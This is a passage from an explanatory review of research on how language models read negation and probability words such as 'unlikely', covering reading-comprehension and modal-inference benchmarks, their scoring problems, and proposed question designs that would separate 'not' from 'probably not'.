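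Newer datasets expand the range of languages and sentence structures more than the range of words. In 2025, Tereza Vrabcová and colleagues published paired examples with and without negation in English, Czech, German and Ukrainian. Thunder-NUBench, also from 2025, tests whether a model can distinguish the negation of a whole sentence from the negation of one part of it, and from a statement that conflicts with the sentence without negating it.

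None of these seven benchmarks has a separate category for probability words with a negative prefix. One likely reason is that these words make it harder to choose the correct answer. Adding "not" to "The patient has pneumonia" changes the answer to "Does the patient have pneumonia?" from "yes" to "no", but someone who adds "it is unlikely that" has to decide between "no", "probably not" and "unknown", and existing schemes differ on which to use. Basmov and colleagues avoided the choice by asking what the Zogloxians did fight for, which neither a sentence with "not" nor one with "unlikely" reveals.

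## Reading tests in which unlikely cancels the answer

Basmov and colleagues gave five language models from 2023 one-sentence texts in which a word such as "unlikely" removes the answer to a question. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 declined to answer after "unlikely" about as reliably as after "not". GPT-4 was less reliable, and Meta's LLaMA 2 and Mistral's Mixtral were much less so. Every model did far worse after "could have" or "if". It is harder to tell whether any of the models interpreted "unlikely" as "probably not" or as "not", because declining to answer is correct under both readings.

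### Why the texts are about invented people

A language model can often answer a question about a text without using the text. GPT-3.5's training data included the fact that Mary Wollstonecraft fought for women's rights, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model used the sentence. Earlier researchers dealt with this by making the text false. But then a wrong answer may not mean that the model misread the text, since it can interpret "Mary Wollstonecraft fought for immigrants' rights" correctly and still answer "women's rights" based on its training data.

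Basmov and colleagues started with 50 simple factual questions from an existing dataset, WebQuestions, choosing ones that ChatGPT answered correctly from memory. Its answers became the texts. They then made three versions of each:

- **Supported:** Mary Wollstonecraft fought for women's rights.
- **Contradicting:** Mary Wollstonecraft fought for immigrants' rights.
- **Imaginary:** The Zogloxians fought for women's rights.

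ChatGPT helped with the substitutions, and the researchers checked and edited each one by hand.

The scores on these plain sentences are F1, which compares the words in the model's answer with those in an accepted answer. For example, "women's rights movement" scores 80 percent against "women's rights", because it has both right words and one extra. All the models were perfect or nearly so on the supported texts. On the contradicting texts, GPT-3.5 scored below 70 percent with both of its prompts, and GPT-4 did with one of its two. On the third version, the imaginary texts, all the models were close to perfect again. They could therefore answer from sentences like these, and the low scores came from the conflict between the text and what they had learned in training.

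*SynthWorlds* (2025) later turned this kind of comparison into a measure, the knowledge advantage:

KA = P(R) − P(S)

P(R) is a model's performance on texts about real entities, and P(S) is its performance on matching texts about synthetic ones. The gap between the supported and imaginary scores is small and positive for the plain sentences above. It is negative for most of the sentences that cancel the answer, where a remembered answer is only a distraction.

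Good invented names are hard to produce. *MemoReason* (2026) also replaces real entities with fictional ones, and its instructions for generating names rule out ordinary first names, slight alterations of real names and joke names. "Zogloxians" might well count as a joke name. "Zorg", an imaginary stew in another of Basmov and colleagues' examples, is the Dutch word for "care". Such flaws probably matter little when the text states the answer outright, as the near-perfect scores suggest. But a name that sounds like a science-fiction parody could lead a model to treat the text as a puzzle and process it more carefully than an ordinary document.

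### Six kinds of sentence

Each text came in six forms. The question, "What did the Zogloxians fight for?", stayed the same throughout.

| Form | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | The Zogloxians fought for women's rights | Women's rights |
| Negation | The Zogloxians did not fight for women's rights | No answer |
| Negative non-factive | It is unlikely that the Zogloxians fought for women's rights | No answer |
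| Modal verb | The Zogloxians could have fought for women's rights | No answer |
| If-clause | If the Zogloxians had fought for women's rights, … | No answer |
| Would-clause | If their society had been progressive, the Zogloxians would have fought for women's rights | No answer |

Changing the question to match the text would have defeated the purpose, because "What might the Zogloxians fight for?" can be answered with "women's rights" from the modal sentence.

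Basmov and colleagues prompted the models to copy the shortest possible answer from the text, or to return "None" if the text contained no answer. They chose the wording by trying several prompts on 100 questions, half of them unanswerable, from SQuAD 2.0, a standard reading test. They kept two prompts for the OpenAI models and one for each of the others. They gave no worked examples, because their test sentences are so regular that a model could learn from a few examples when to write "None" without understanding why.

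For the five forms without an answer, a response is either right or wrong, so the score is the percentage of texts on which the model abstained. With 50 texts, each counts for two points. If a model abstains 80 percent of the time in the long run, its score would have a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or about 5.7 points, across different sets of 50 texts. Small differences between models may therefore be due to chance.

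### How often the models abstained

Basmov and colleagues present the scores as bar charts without exact figures, so the pattern is clearer than the size of the drops. On the imaginary texts, every model except Mixtral handled plain negation well, though slightly less well than affirmative sentences. "Unlikely" greatly reduced accuracy in most models, above all LLaMA 2 and Mixtral. GPT-3.5 was the exception, especially with the second prompt, where it was about as accurate with "unlikely" as with "not". This put it ahead of GPT-4, which was stronger in most other respects.

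The modal verbs and the two kinds of conditional were harder than "unlikely" for all the models, and the modal verbs were especially hard. Basmov and colleagues explain this by saying that modals and conditionals require thinking about alternative situations, which "not" doesn't. They suggest that "unlikely" falls in between because it combines negation with modality. On their interpretation, GPT-3.5 treated it as a negation, while the other models treated it as a modal or as something intermediate.

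That explanation fits the order of difficulty, but the scores can't establish it. If GPT-3.5 abstains equally often after "not" and "unlikely", the two words have the same effect on whether the model answers, but it may still distinguish their meanings.

Basmov and colleagues also found that in 94.64 percent of its mistakes on the imaginary texts, GPT-3.5 ignored the cancelling words and answered as if the sentence were affirmative. This figure covers all five forms, and most of the mistakes presumably came from modals and conditionals, since GPT-3.5 made few with "unlikely".

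The design also makes such a high figure almost inevitable. A model that fails to abstain has to give some answer, it has no stored information about the Zogloxians, and "women's rights" is the only phrase in the sentence that fits the question. The model may have overlooked "could have", but it may also have treated the question as a request for the most relevant phrase. The required format ruled out "possibly women's rights", which would have been a good answer. The mistake is harder to excuse this way when the sentence says "unlikely", because nobody who understood it would offer "women's rights" as the best available guess.

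### When the model remembers an answer

The supported and contradicting texts also came in all six forms. After "unlikely", the correct answer is "None" whether the text is about Wollstonecraft or the Zogloxians, so a model that used only the text would score the same on all three versions.

None of the models did so consistently. On the sentences that cancel the answer, they generally abstained less often when the cancelled claim was true and, except for LLaMA 2, more often when it was false. The differences were largest for modals and conditionals. The models' own knowledge had seemed to have almost no effect on GPT-4 (with its second prompt), LLaMA 2 and Mixtral on affirmative sentences, but it influenced them here.

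The models score higher on the contradicting texts because they tend to abstain when a text contradicts what they have memorized, not because they read better. They abstain even when the text contains the answer, and these wrong abstentions made up 93 percent of the mistakes on contradicting affirmative texts. In texts with "could have", answering "None" happens to be correct.

Models also made mistakes by answering from memory. After reading "The Deutsche Mark may be the currency of Germany now", one model replied that the currency was the euro, which is true but isn't in the text. Basmov and colleagues manually analyzed 2,880 responses to the supported and contradicting texts, and attribute 22 percent of all errors on the contradicting texts to answering from memory. These errors were most common with plain negation (69 percent), followed by "unlikely" (16 percent).

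Their working hypothesis is that the models first determine whether the text answers the question and then compare the result with memorized information. The table shows what this hypothesis predicts.

| Text | If the model first decides that there is no answer | If it first decides that there is one |
|---|---|---|
| Imaginary | Abstains | Copies the answer |
| Supported | Abstains or gives the remembered answer | Copies the answer |
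| Contradicting | Abstains or gives the remembered answer | Usually abstains |

On the supported texts, the remembered answer and the copied answer are the same words, so a wrong response doesn't show whether the model used memory or the text. On the contradicting texts, a correct abstention can follow from either first decision. Only the imaginary texts distinguish the two routes, which is a better reason to use invented entities than the concern about inflated scores.

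The hypothesis also gives a second check on whether a model treats "unlikely" like "not". All the models handled plain negation best on the imaginary texts, whereas most handled modals best on the contradicting ones. With "unlikely", GPT-3.5 followed the negation pattern, and GPT-4 and Mixtral followed the modal pattern. This supports Basmov and colleagues' interpretation of GPT-3.5 somewhat more than the abstention rates do. But LLaMA 2 also followed the negation pattern, although it scored much lower on "unlikely" than on "not". It tended to give remembered answers wherever the text conflicted with them, so the comparison is weak evidence of how it interpreted the word.

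Researchers disagree about whether a model should abstain when a text conflicts with what it knows. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) puts a false answer into a retrieved passage and counts abstention as correct. Basmov and colleagues count "immigrants' rights", the answer in the text, as the correct response to the false sentence about Wollstonecraft. Abstaining is reasonable for a system that should protect its users from bad sources, and giving the text's answer is reasonable for one that should report what a document says. When the text says "unlikely", abstaining is correct under both rules because the text gives no answer.

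### What better prompts repaired

Basmov and colleagues tried three ways to improve the results. In the first, they instructed the model to ignore world knowledge and use only the text. In the second, they kept that instruction, then asked whether the text contained evidence for the model's answer, and changed the answer to "None" if the model output "no". In the third, they combined the instruction with "Let's think step by step".

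The instruction helped most models, and the follow-up question usually helped further. Step-by-step reasoning had improved every model on the 100 SQuAD questions, but on the new sentences it helped some, including GPT-4 and LLaMA 2, and hurt others, including Mixtral. No method produced perfect scores. Modals and conditionals remained harder than negation, and remembered answers still affected the results, though less than before, especially in GPT-4. The published comparison averages over all five forms, so it doesn't show how much any method helped with "unlikely".

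Part of the gain from the follow-up question comes from the setup. The question can change an answer to "None" but never the reverse, so it can't lower the score on texts where "None" is always correct. A model that replied "no" to every follow-up question would score 100 percent on them. To judge whether the method improves comprehension, one would also need to know how many correct answers it changes to "None" on affirmative texts, which the averages exclude.

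### An earlier test with "hope" and "believe"

The same researchers had found a related weakness a year earlier. In *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2023) gave models two texts and asked whether the second was true, false or neutral given the first. In some pairs, the second text replaced a name with "someone". For example, if Crown Princess Mary of Denmark has given birth to a healthy baby boy, then someone has. In other pairs, the second text used a broader term. For example, "She planted blue and purple pansies" implies "She planted pansies".

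They then put each first text under 23 non-factive expressions, such as "I hope" and "They believe". Hoping that the princess has had her baby doesn't imply that anyone has had one, so the correct answer is now always "neutral". The table shows how often each reader still answered "true".

| Reader | "Someone", plain | "Someone", under a non-factive | Broader term, plain | Broader term, under a non-factive |
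|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 0% | 89% | 1% |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) | 39% | 51% | 25% | 29% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, March 2023 | 53% | 57% | 43% | 60% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 | 9% | 4% | 21% | 13% |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 84% | 55% | 39% | 16% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 100% | 97% | 70% | 44% |
| LLaMA 2 | 31% | 30% | 36% | 34% |

Adding "I hope" or "They believe" made two of the GPT-3.5 models more likely to label the conclusion true. With the March version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, this happened even for conclusions that never followed. It labeled "Susan made a long dress for Jill" and similar sentences true in 37 percent of the plain cases, and in 53 percent when the first text began with an expression like "They believe". Basmov and colleagues point out that overlapping words can't explain the increase, because the added expression makes the two texts less alike. GPT-4's answers changed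 in the right direction, but the June version still labeled nearly all of the "someone" conclusions true.

People had almost no trouble with this task, although ordinary readers had disagreed a good deal when de Marneffe, Manning and Potts asked them whether events had happened. The narrower question and simpler sentences probably explain much of the difference. The researchers also already knew that the five annotators were reliable.

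Adverbs gave similar results. "Mike allegedly worked all night" leaves open whether he did, and people said so every time in a sample of such pairs. Across nine adverbs, including "probably" and "possibly", the March version of GPT-4 answered correctly 70 percent of the time and the June version 38 percent. No other model reached 20 percent.

With step-by-step reasoning, the March version of GPT-3.5 Turbo answered "neutral" far more often, both where that was correct and where it was wrong. With "someone" under a non-factive, its correct "neutral" answers rose from 40 to 99 percent. On the plain pairs, its incorrect "neutral" answers rose from 34 to 90 percent. Basmov and colleagues read 55 of the explanations and found none in which the model based its decision on the non-factive expression. Given "It was reported that every alien used some quarters", it correctly called "Every alien used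 coins" neutral, but its explanation was that the second text didn't specify the type of coin.

None of the 23 expressions conveyed doubt, and Basmov and colleagues list "I doubt" and negative prefixes among the things they hadn't tried. The 2024 test covers "unlikely", but the step-by-step result reveals a weakness in it. When the same response is always correct, a model with a general preference for that response can appear to understand.

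### Four questions that would separate the readings

The affirmative texts do catch a model that always writes "None". They don't catch one that writes "None" whenever a sentence contains something negative, and such a model would get full marks for "unlikely". More questions about the same sentence would reveal more:

1. What did the Zogloxians fight for?
2. Did they fight for women's rights? (Yes, no, or the text doesn't settle it.)
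3. Does the text make it more likely that they did or that they didn't, or does it favour neither?
4. Does the text rule out that they fought for women's rights?

The table gives the answers that fit each way of reading "It is unlikely that the Zogloxians fought for women's rights".

| "Unlikely" read as | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the word has no effect) | Women's rights | Yes | They did | No |
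| Likely | No answer | Not settled | They did | No |
| Possibly | No answer | Not settled | Neither | No |
| Probably not | No answer | Not settled | They didn't | No |
| Not | No answer | No | They didn't | Yes |

"Probably not" is the correct reading. Basmov and colleagues asked only question 1, which separates the top row from the other four but can't separate those four from one another. Questions 2 and 3 together separate all five rows.

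Question 4 checks what a reader means by answering "no" to question 2. Many people would say "no" when they mean "probably not", as the readers did when de Marneffe and colleagues offered them no label for a negative leaning. Someone who answers "no" to both questions has understood that the matter is open and said "no" for "probably not", while someone who answers "yes" to question 4 has misread the sentence.

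The same table can be used as an answer key for control sentences. It gives the correct answers after a plain affirmative, "It is likely that", "It is possible that", "It is unlikely that" and a plain negation. "It is impossible that", in its epistemic sense, has the same answers as the negation. A model that always preferred "None" or "not settled" could not get every sentence right, because the correct answer changes with the sentence. The least certain answer in the table is "neither" after "possible", because people take the word to mean a probability of about 37 percent on average but hear it as pointing towards the event happening.

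A model that picked answers at random, treating question 1 as a choice between answering and abstaining, would get all four questions right one time in 36 (1/2 × 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/2). On the original test, it would be right half the time.

Each question should go into a separate conversation, so that one answer can't influence the next. The wording of the neutral option should also vary. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) compares prompts that differ only in such details, for example by replacing "Unknown" with "Indeterminate" or with a letter. "None" is especially risky because it can also mean that the Zogloxians fought for nothing. After a plain negation, a model could answer "None" in that sense and get credit for abstaining.

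### Tests on newer models

No published study appears to have repeated the 2024 test on models from 2025 or 2026. Its scores therefore show how 2023 models behaved, and current models may well do much better. Several recent studies examine related questions, but none tests "unlikely" with abstention as the correct response.

*It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Wastl and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this subject. It presented 3,462 false claims in 19 different ways to 18 open models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. A model counted as persuaded that, for example, London is the capital of France only if it affirmed this and denied that Paris is. "Might", counterfactuals and reports of someone else's belief were among the least persuasive forms. The claims stayed the same across forms, so the models evidently gave such wording some weight. But every claim contradicted facts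 the models had learned, as in Basmov and colleagues' contradicting texts, so a rejection could come from memory. None of the 19 forms was a negative non-factive.

*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts* (2026) uses 18 epistemic verbs in questions of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" and compares results when X is true and when it is false. The correct answer is always "yes", so the test can show that the truth of X interferes with reading, but not whether a model knows that "believe" doesn't settle whether X is true.

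Even plain negation still causes errors in some settings. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, partly on invented entities. When a negation excluded the original answer, the models had to give a suitable alternative, but they changed their answer in only 29 to 63 percent of cases. Finding a replacement is a different skill from noticing that a text gives no answer, but the low rates are still a reason not to assume that newer models have solved that simpler task.

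Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, used the newest models and measured changes in their probability estimates. A model first estimates how probable a hypothesis is, then gets a sentence that should raise or lower the estimate. The sentence is presented either as something "you learned" or after the words "Someone said that". Across 15 combinations of model and settings, the estimates moved in the expected direction by 16 to 29 points on average. Presenting the sentence as hearsay reduced the movement by 2 to 9 points in 13 of the combinations, including those with GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. It also made movements in the wrong direction more common, at least in the first seven combinations tested. There is no human standard for how large the reduction should be, and hearsay is some evidence, so a small reduction isn't necessarily a mistake.

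Jhang's method could be adapted to "unlikely". Suppose a hypothesis has a 90 percent chance if the added sentence is true and a 50 percent chance if it is false, and the sentence is initially as likely to be true as false. The hypothesis then starts at 70 percent. A model that ignores "unlikely" should move to 90 percent, and one that reads it as "not" should move to 50. If "unlikely" means 20 percent, a correct reading should give 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 50, or 58 percent. Because the gap between 50 and 58 is small, the experiment would need many sentences, but it would distinguish "not" from "probably not" without asking the model about the word.

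## Tests of inference with probability words and negated questions

Researchers have tested what language models infer from "probably", "might" and "must", but apparently not from "unlikely". In a July 2026 benchmark by Hasan and colleagues, only nine of 29 models beat random guessing on the main measure. Many small models gave mostly the same answer, "yes" or "no", whatever the question, which is a real failure of reasoning. The strongest models lost marks mostly on negated questions, such as "Is it not correct that Savir will probably be there?", but many of those losses may come from how the benchmark scores answers.

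### How the benchmark works

Hasan and colleagues generated 14,320 prompts from 15 templates. Each prompt states one or more premises and asks about a conclusion. For example, one prompt states that Savir will probably come to a party and asks whether it is true that he might come. Eleven templates contain valid inferences, based on Yalcin's work. The other four cover three invalid ones:

- Savir might come, so he will probably come.
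- Savir will probably come, so it is certain that he will.
- Savir will probably come and Ashwin will probably come, so they will probably both come. (This one has two templates.)

Each conclusion appears in five question forms, and each form has a negated version. The table gives the accuracy of all 29 models together.

| Affirmative question | Accuracy | Negated question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
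| Is it true that…? | 71% | Is it false that…? | 58% |
| Is it correct that…? | 70% | Is it incorrect that…? | 56% |
| Is it probable that…? | 71% | Is it not probable that…? | 57% |
| Is it valid to conclude that…? | 68% | Is it invalid to conclude that…? | 49% |
| Does it follow that…? | 68% | Does it not follow that…? | 29% |

If an inference is valid, the correct answer is "yes" to the affirmative question and "no" to the negated one, and the reverse if it is invalid. The prompts also vary the people's names and the social event, which made little difference. The gap between a model's best and worst event averaged 3.4 points.

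### The competence floor

Ordinary accuracy can hide a model's preference for one answer. The smallest Qwen 3 model got 54.8 percent of the questions right by saying "yes" to nearly everything. Hasan and colleagues therefore calculate accuracy separately for questions where "yes" is correct and questions where "no" is correct. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.7:

| | Affirmative question | Negated question |
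|---|---|---|
| Valid inference | 89.2% ("yes" is correct) | 76.2% ("no" is correct) |
| Invalid inference | 87.0% ("no" is correct) | 24.8% ("yes" is correct) |

The measures follow from these four numbers:

- Acc(Yes) = (0.892 + 0.248) / 2 = 0.570
- Acc(No) = (0.762 + 0.870) / 2 = 0.816
- Bias = Acc(Yes) − Acc(No) = −0.246, a preference for "no"
- Competence floor = the smaller of Acc(Yes) and Acc(No) = 0.570

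A model that always gives the same answer has a floor of 0, and one that guesses at random has a floor of 0.5. The smallest Qwen 3 model has a floor of 0.095, and the 31-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 has the highest, 0.675.

Negation can't fully explain the low floors. When Hasan and colleagues recalculated them from the affirmative questions alone, only ten models passed 0.5, and the two versions of the floor correlated closely (0.90). The 19 models that still failed are all open models with at most 32 billion parameters. Mistral 7B, for example, accepted 84 percent of the valid inferences but rejected only 31 percent of the invalid ones.

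Most of the stronger models do far better on this version. Opus 4.7 rises from 0.570 to 0.870 and the largest Gemma 4 from 0.675 to 0.977, so their low scores come mainly from the negated questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is an exception, as its lowest score is about 0.65 on both versions.

Some of Sonnet's answers marked as errors involve inferring from two probable claims that both are probably true together. Sonnet rejected 96.5 percent of these inferences when they concerned two people at one event, but only 56.5 percent when the premises were that Savir will probably attend the event and will probably give a presentation. The benchmark counts both kinds as invalid. But someone who gives a presentation at an event also attends it, so if Savir will probably give the presentation, it is equally probable that he will do both. "Yes" is therefore a sensible answer, and the lower score isn't clear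 evidence of a fallacy.

### "Is it incorrect that" and "Is it not correct that"

To test whether the form of the negation matters, Hasan and colleagues added two questions, "Is it not correct that…?" and "Is it not valid to conclude that…?", and compared them with the versions that use the prefixed words "incorrect" and "invalid". The correct answers are the same for both forms, but the models together scored 52.3 percent with the prefixes and 33.6 percent with "not". Sonnet 4.6 fell from 78.5 to 17.5 percent, and Opus 4.7 from 78.1 to 20.8 percent. Of the 29 models, 25 scored higher with the prefixes.

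A score of 17.5 percent on yes-or-no questions is too low to come from guessing. English speakers often use "Is it not correct that…?" to ask for agreement, as a lawyer does with a witness, and a witness who agrees says "yes". Hasan and colleagues recognise this ambiguity and included the prefixes partly as an unambiguous comparison. They conclude that the ambiguous form confuses the models. But a confused model should make different mistakes from one that treats the question as a request for agreement, and the published figures are detailed enough to distinguish the two.

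Let a be the proportion of valid inferences to which a model answers "yes", and b the proportion of invalid ones. Since 11 of the 15 templates are valid:

- Proportion of "yes" answers = (11a + 4b) / 15
- Accuracy on negated questions = (11(1 − a) + 4b) / 15

Hasan and colleagues report both quantities on the left for each model, so we can solve for a and b. The table shows the results, as percentages of "yes" answers, for five of the models with the largest gaps.

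| Model | Prefix, valid | Prefix, invalid | "Not", valid | "Not", invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | 28 | 81 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 54 | 96 | 54 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 4 | 27 | 92 | 30 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 | 68 | 63 | 38 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 23 | 26 | 69 | 28 |
| Answer key | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

A model that took "Is it not correct that…?" as a request for agreement would say "yes" to the valid inferences and "no" to the invalid ones. A confused model would say "yes" about equally often to both. All five models said "yes" much more often to the valid inferences, so they were still distinguishing them from the invalid ones. Much of the drop in their scores therefore seems to reflect a different understanding of the question.

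The results for "Does it not follow that…?" support the same conclusion. The largest Gemma 4 got 98 percent of all affirmative questions right, but only half of the "follow" questions when affirmative and negated versions are counted together. It must therefore have got nearly all the negated "follow" questions wrong, which would be hard to do without distinguishing conclusions that follow from those that don't.

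### How people and newer models answer negative questions

This benchmark has no human baseline. Hasan and colleagues call adding one "the natural next step". Without a baseline, nobody can tell how many English speakers would also fail on questions of the form "Is it not correct that…?".

An English speaker who disagrees can answer "Do you not agree?" with either "yes" or "no" and mean the same thing, as Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) note in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*. They tested how eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, use "yes" and "no" in six languages. The models read short stories about right and wrong and had to begin each reply with "yes" or "no" and then complete the sentence. Another model then judged what the whole sentence asserted.

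The meaning of "yes" depended heavily on how the question was worded. "Yes" meant the positive claim (that the act was wrong) 97 percent of the time after "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?" and similar English questions, and 99 percent of the time after "Don't you think…?" After "Do you not agree…?" and "Do you not oppose…?", it had the positive meaning only 22 percent of the time, so "yes" usually meant "I do not agree" or "I do not oppose".

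Huang and colleagues didn't test "Is it not correct that…?", which has an adjective like the first question but a separate "not" like the last, so their results don't predict how a model will interpret it. The results do show that a reply's opening word alone, which is all Hasan and colleagues scored, is a poor measure of the model's answer. When scored by a fixed rule, the opening word conflicted with the rest of the sentence in 31.3 percent of replies to negative questions and 3.3 percent of replies to plain ones.

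### When neither "true" nor "false" follows

The answer key has another problem, which also affects the questions with prefixes. Suppose a prompt reads "Savir might be at the party. Is it false that it is probable that Savir will be at the party?" The key's answer is "yes", because "might" doesn't entail "probably". But the question is whether the conclusion is false, and the premise doesn't settle that either. The chance that Savir will be there could be 10 percent or 90 percent. A careful reader forced to choose could answer "no" both when asked if the conclusion is true and when asked if it is false.

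The same is true of joining two probable claims. If Savir and Ashwin each have a 60 percent chance of coming, the chance that both come is between 20 and 60 percent, depending on whether they tend to go to the same parties. Only the questions about what follows, or what can validly be concluded, have a definite answer.

Consider a hypothetical reader who reasons perfectly but answers "no" whenever the premises do not settle the question, and who takes "Does it not follow that…?" as a request for agreement. Invalid inferences make up 4/15 of the questions, and half of those are negated, so this reader would lose 4/30 of the marks on the "true", "correct" and "probable" forms and score 87 percent. The table compares this prediction with two models' scores.

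| Question form, both versions | Predicted | Gemma 4 31B | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid or invalid to conclude | 100% | 100% | 84% |
| True or false | 87% | 85% | 83% |
| Correct or incorrect | 87% | 87% | 82% |
| Probable or not probable | 87% | 88% | 78% |
| Follow or not follow | 50% | 50% | 51% |

The match with Gemma is very close. Opus has a similar pattern but also makes other mistakes. The imaginary reader's competence floor would be 0.60, and only three of the 29 models exceed that. A floor slightly above 0.5 is therefore weak evidence that a strong model reasons badly.

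A general preference for "no" could produce some of the same answers. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found such a preference in several models, regardless of what "no" implied in context. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that yes-or-no questions drew more negative responses than multiple-choice questions about the same facts. A preference for "no" can't explain Gemma's perfect score on the "valid" questions, which required it to say "yes" whenever a conclusion was invalid, but it could still explain the answers of Opus and the others. Adding "the premises don't settle it" as a third answer would help to distinguish the two explanations.

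Some models have trouble with prefix negation even when the question is unambiguous. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, asked open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters whether a proposed answer to a question was correct or whether it was incorrect. They measured how well the replies separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the question used "incorrect", the models' replies scored 0.665. A simple predictor that used the models' internal activations scored 0.802 on the same inputs, after the researchers removed the part of the activations associated with how the answer had to be expressed. The models often gave the wrong reply even though their activations contained the information they needed, so ambiguity in the question can't explain all their mistakes.

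### Earlier tests of "might", "must" and "doubt"

Hasan and colleagues built on *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), which used the modal verbs without "probably". Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang tested 29 models of the GPT-4 generation and earlier. Their questions had the form "From these premises, can we infer this conclusion?", which avoids the problem of conclusions that are neither established nor false. On inferences whose validity is uncontroversial, the best model, Llama 3.1 405B, got 89.5 percent right, and GPT-3.5 Turbo got between 54 and 57 percent.

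Nearly all the models accepted one fallacy, which is to infer that two things might both be true because each might be true. For example, a lost set of keys might be on the upper floor, and it might be on the lower one, but there is no chance that it is on both. Inferring that two claims are probably both true because each is probable is a similar error.

The most interesting errors involved "not must" and "might not", which are equivalent by duality. One example has the premises "Either Fido is inside or Fido must be in the garden" and "It's not the case that Fido must be in the garden". Someone who knows only that Fido is in one of those places can accept both premises, the second because he may be inside. The premises don't prove that he is inside, although the argument looks like ordinary elimination.

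Many models accepted that argument but rejected the same argument with "Fido might not be in the garden" as the second premise. They also agreed that "might not" implies "not must", so their answers were inconsistent. Holliday and colleagues suggest that the models had overgeneralised from the simple argument "p or q, not q, so p". Of the two premises, only "It's not the case that Fido must be in the garden" has the form "not q". Asking all the questions in one conversation often failed to make the answers consistent, and the order of the questions made a large difference.

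*Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models* (Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen, 2025) tested whether models choose the right modal for a situation. In one story, a toy is hidden in one of three boxes. If two boxes are ruled out, the toy "must" be in the third, but if only one is ruled out, it "might" be in either of the others. Eight open models from 2024 or earlier chose between words like "must" and words like "might".

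Qwen2.5-72B was right 95.3 percent of the time and got both versions of a story right in 90.7 percent of pairs. The small Qwen2-7B was right 51.2 percent of the time but got both versions right in only 2.4 percent of pairs. Random guessing would get a quarter of the pairs right, so Qwen2-7B must have chosen the same kind of modal for both versions of almost every story, which is the weakness that the competence floor detects. Most models did better when the right answer was "must" than when it was "might", which suggests that leaving a question open was harder for them.

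In the other experiment, the models read stories in which one character moves an object while another is away, and then chose "know", "believe" or "doubt" to complete statements about facts or the characters' beliefs. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, was right 72.8 percent of the time. Six of the eight models did worse when the right verb was "doubt", but the two large Llama models did better, so the results don't show that "doubt" is harder for models in general. Li and colleagues deliberately left out negation because it changes how strong an expression is, as in the difference between "certain that not" and "not certain that".

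Neither study tested people on the questions it gave the models. Holliday and colleagues relied on the judgments of linguists and philosophers. Li and colleagues cite a study in which adults scored 97 to 100 percent on a similar task with "may" and "have to", so the small models' errors on the hidden-toy stories are probably real. Ordinary readers might make some of the same mistakes as the models on the more complicated arguments about Fido.

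### Step-by-step reasoning

Hasan and colleagues tested immediate answers by turning off step-by-step reasoning in Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 and setting OpenAI's open model GPT-oss to its lowest reasoning level. The smallest DeepSeek-R1 model was built to reason before answering, and without that reasoning it failed to give a clear "yes" or "no" 61.5 percent of the time. Its floor of 0.001 is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform in normal use.

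Step-by-step reasoning would probably raise many of the scores. In the tests by Holliday and colleagues, asking for it raised Claude 3 Opus from 74.0 to 89.8 percent and Mistral 7B from 49.2 to 70.3 percent. It added only one point for Llama 3.1 405B, and even the best models still made systematic mistakes. No published study appears to have repeated the probability benchmark with reasoning enabled.

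The closest results for newer reasoning models come from formal logic. In *Not What You Meant*, Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026) gave models sets of rules such as "b is true if c is not true", with an explicit definition of "not". Some rules were circular, so the right answer depended on that definition. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered every question in the main test correctly. Three open models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, scored between 31 and 74 percent.

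A third reasoning model, o4-mini, scored at least 98 percent with three of the definitions but 81 percent with the one that leaves circular claims undefined. It often identified a claim as undefined but then answered "false". Readers make a similar mistake when they take "unlikely" to mean "not", although o4-mini was solving a logic puzzle, not interpreting a word of doubt. The perfect scores suggest that strong models can follow a stated meaning of "not". Adding an instruction such as "Answer yes if the conclusion does not follow" to the probability benchmark would therefore show how many of the errors on "Does it not follow that…?" remain when the meaning is stated.

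### What the results imply for "unlikely"

Most of these prompts put the negation in the question, whereas "unlikely" usually appears in the text that a model has to interpret. Models scored better with "incorrect" than with "not correct", but that doesn't mean they understand "unlikely" better than "not likely". The separate "not" caused trouble because it can turn a question into a request for agreement, which it can't do in a statement. Also, a claim is either correct or incorrect, so a model can interpret "incorrect" perfectly and still take "unlikely" to mean "not".

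One template comes closer to testing "unlikely" because it includes a premise that expresses doubt. In one example, Ashwin will go to the party if Savir does, and Ashwin is probably not going, so Savir probably isn't either. The models scored 54.7 percent on this inference and 69.5 percent on its positive counterpart, in which Savir is probably going, so Ashwin probably is too. The difference may have nothing to do with "probably not", since the negative version also requires reasoning backwards through the conditional. Replacing "Ashwin is probably not going" with "It is unlikely that Ashwin is going" would leave the logic unchanged, so any further drop in accuracy would come from the wording.

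## Why models ignore or misread the doubt

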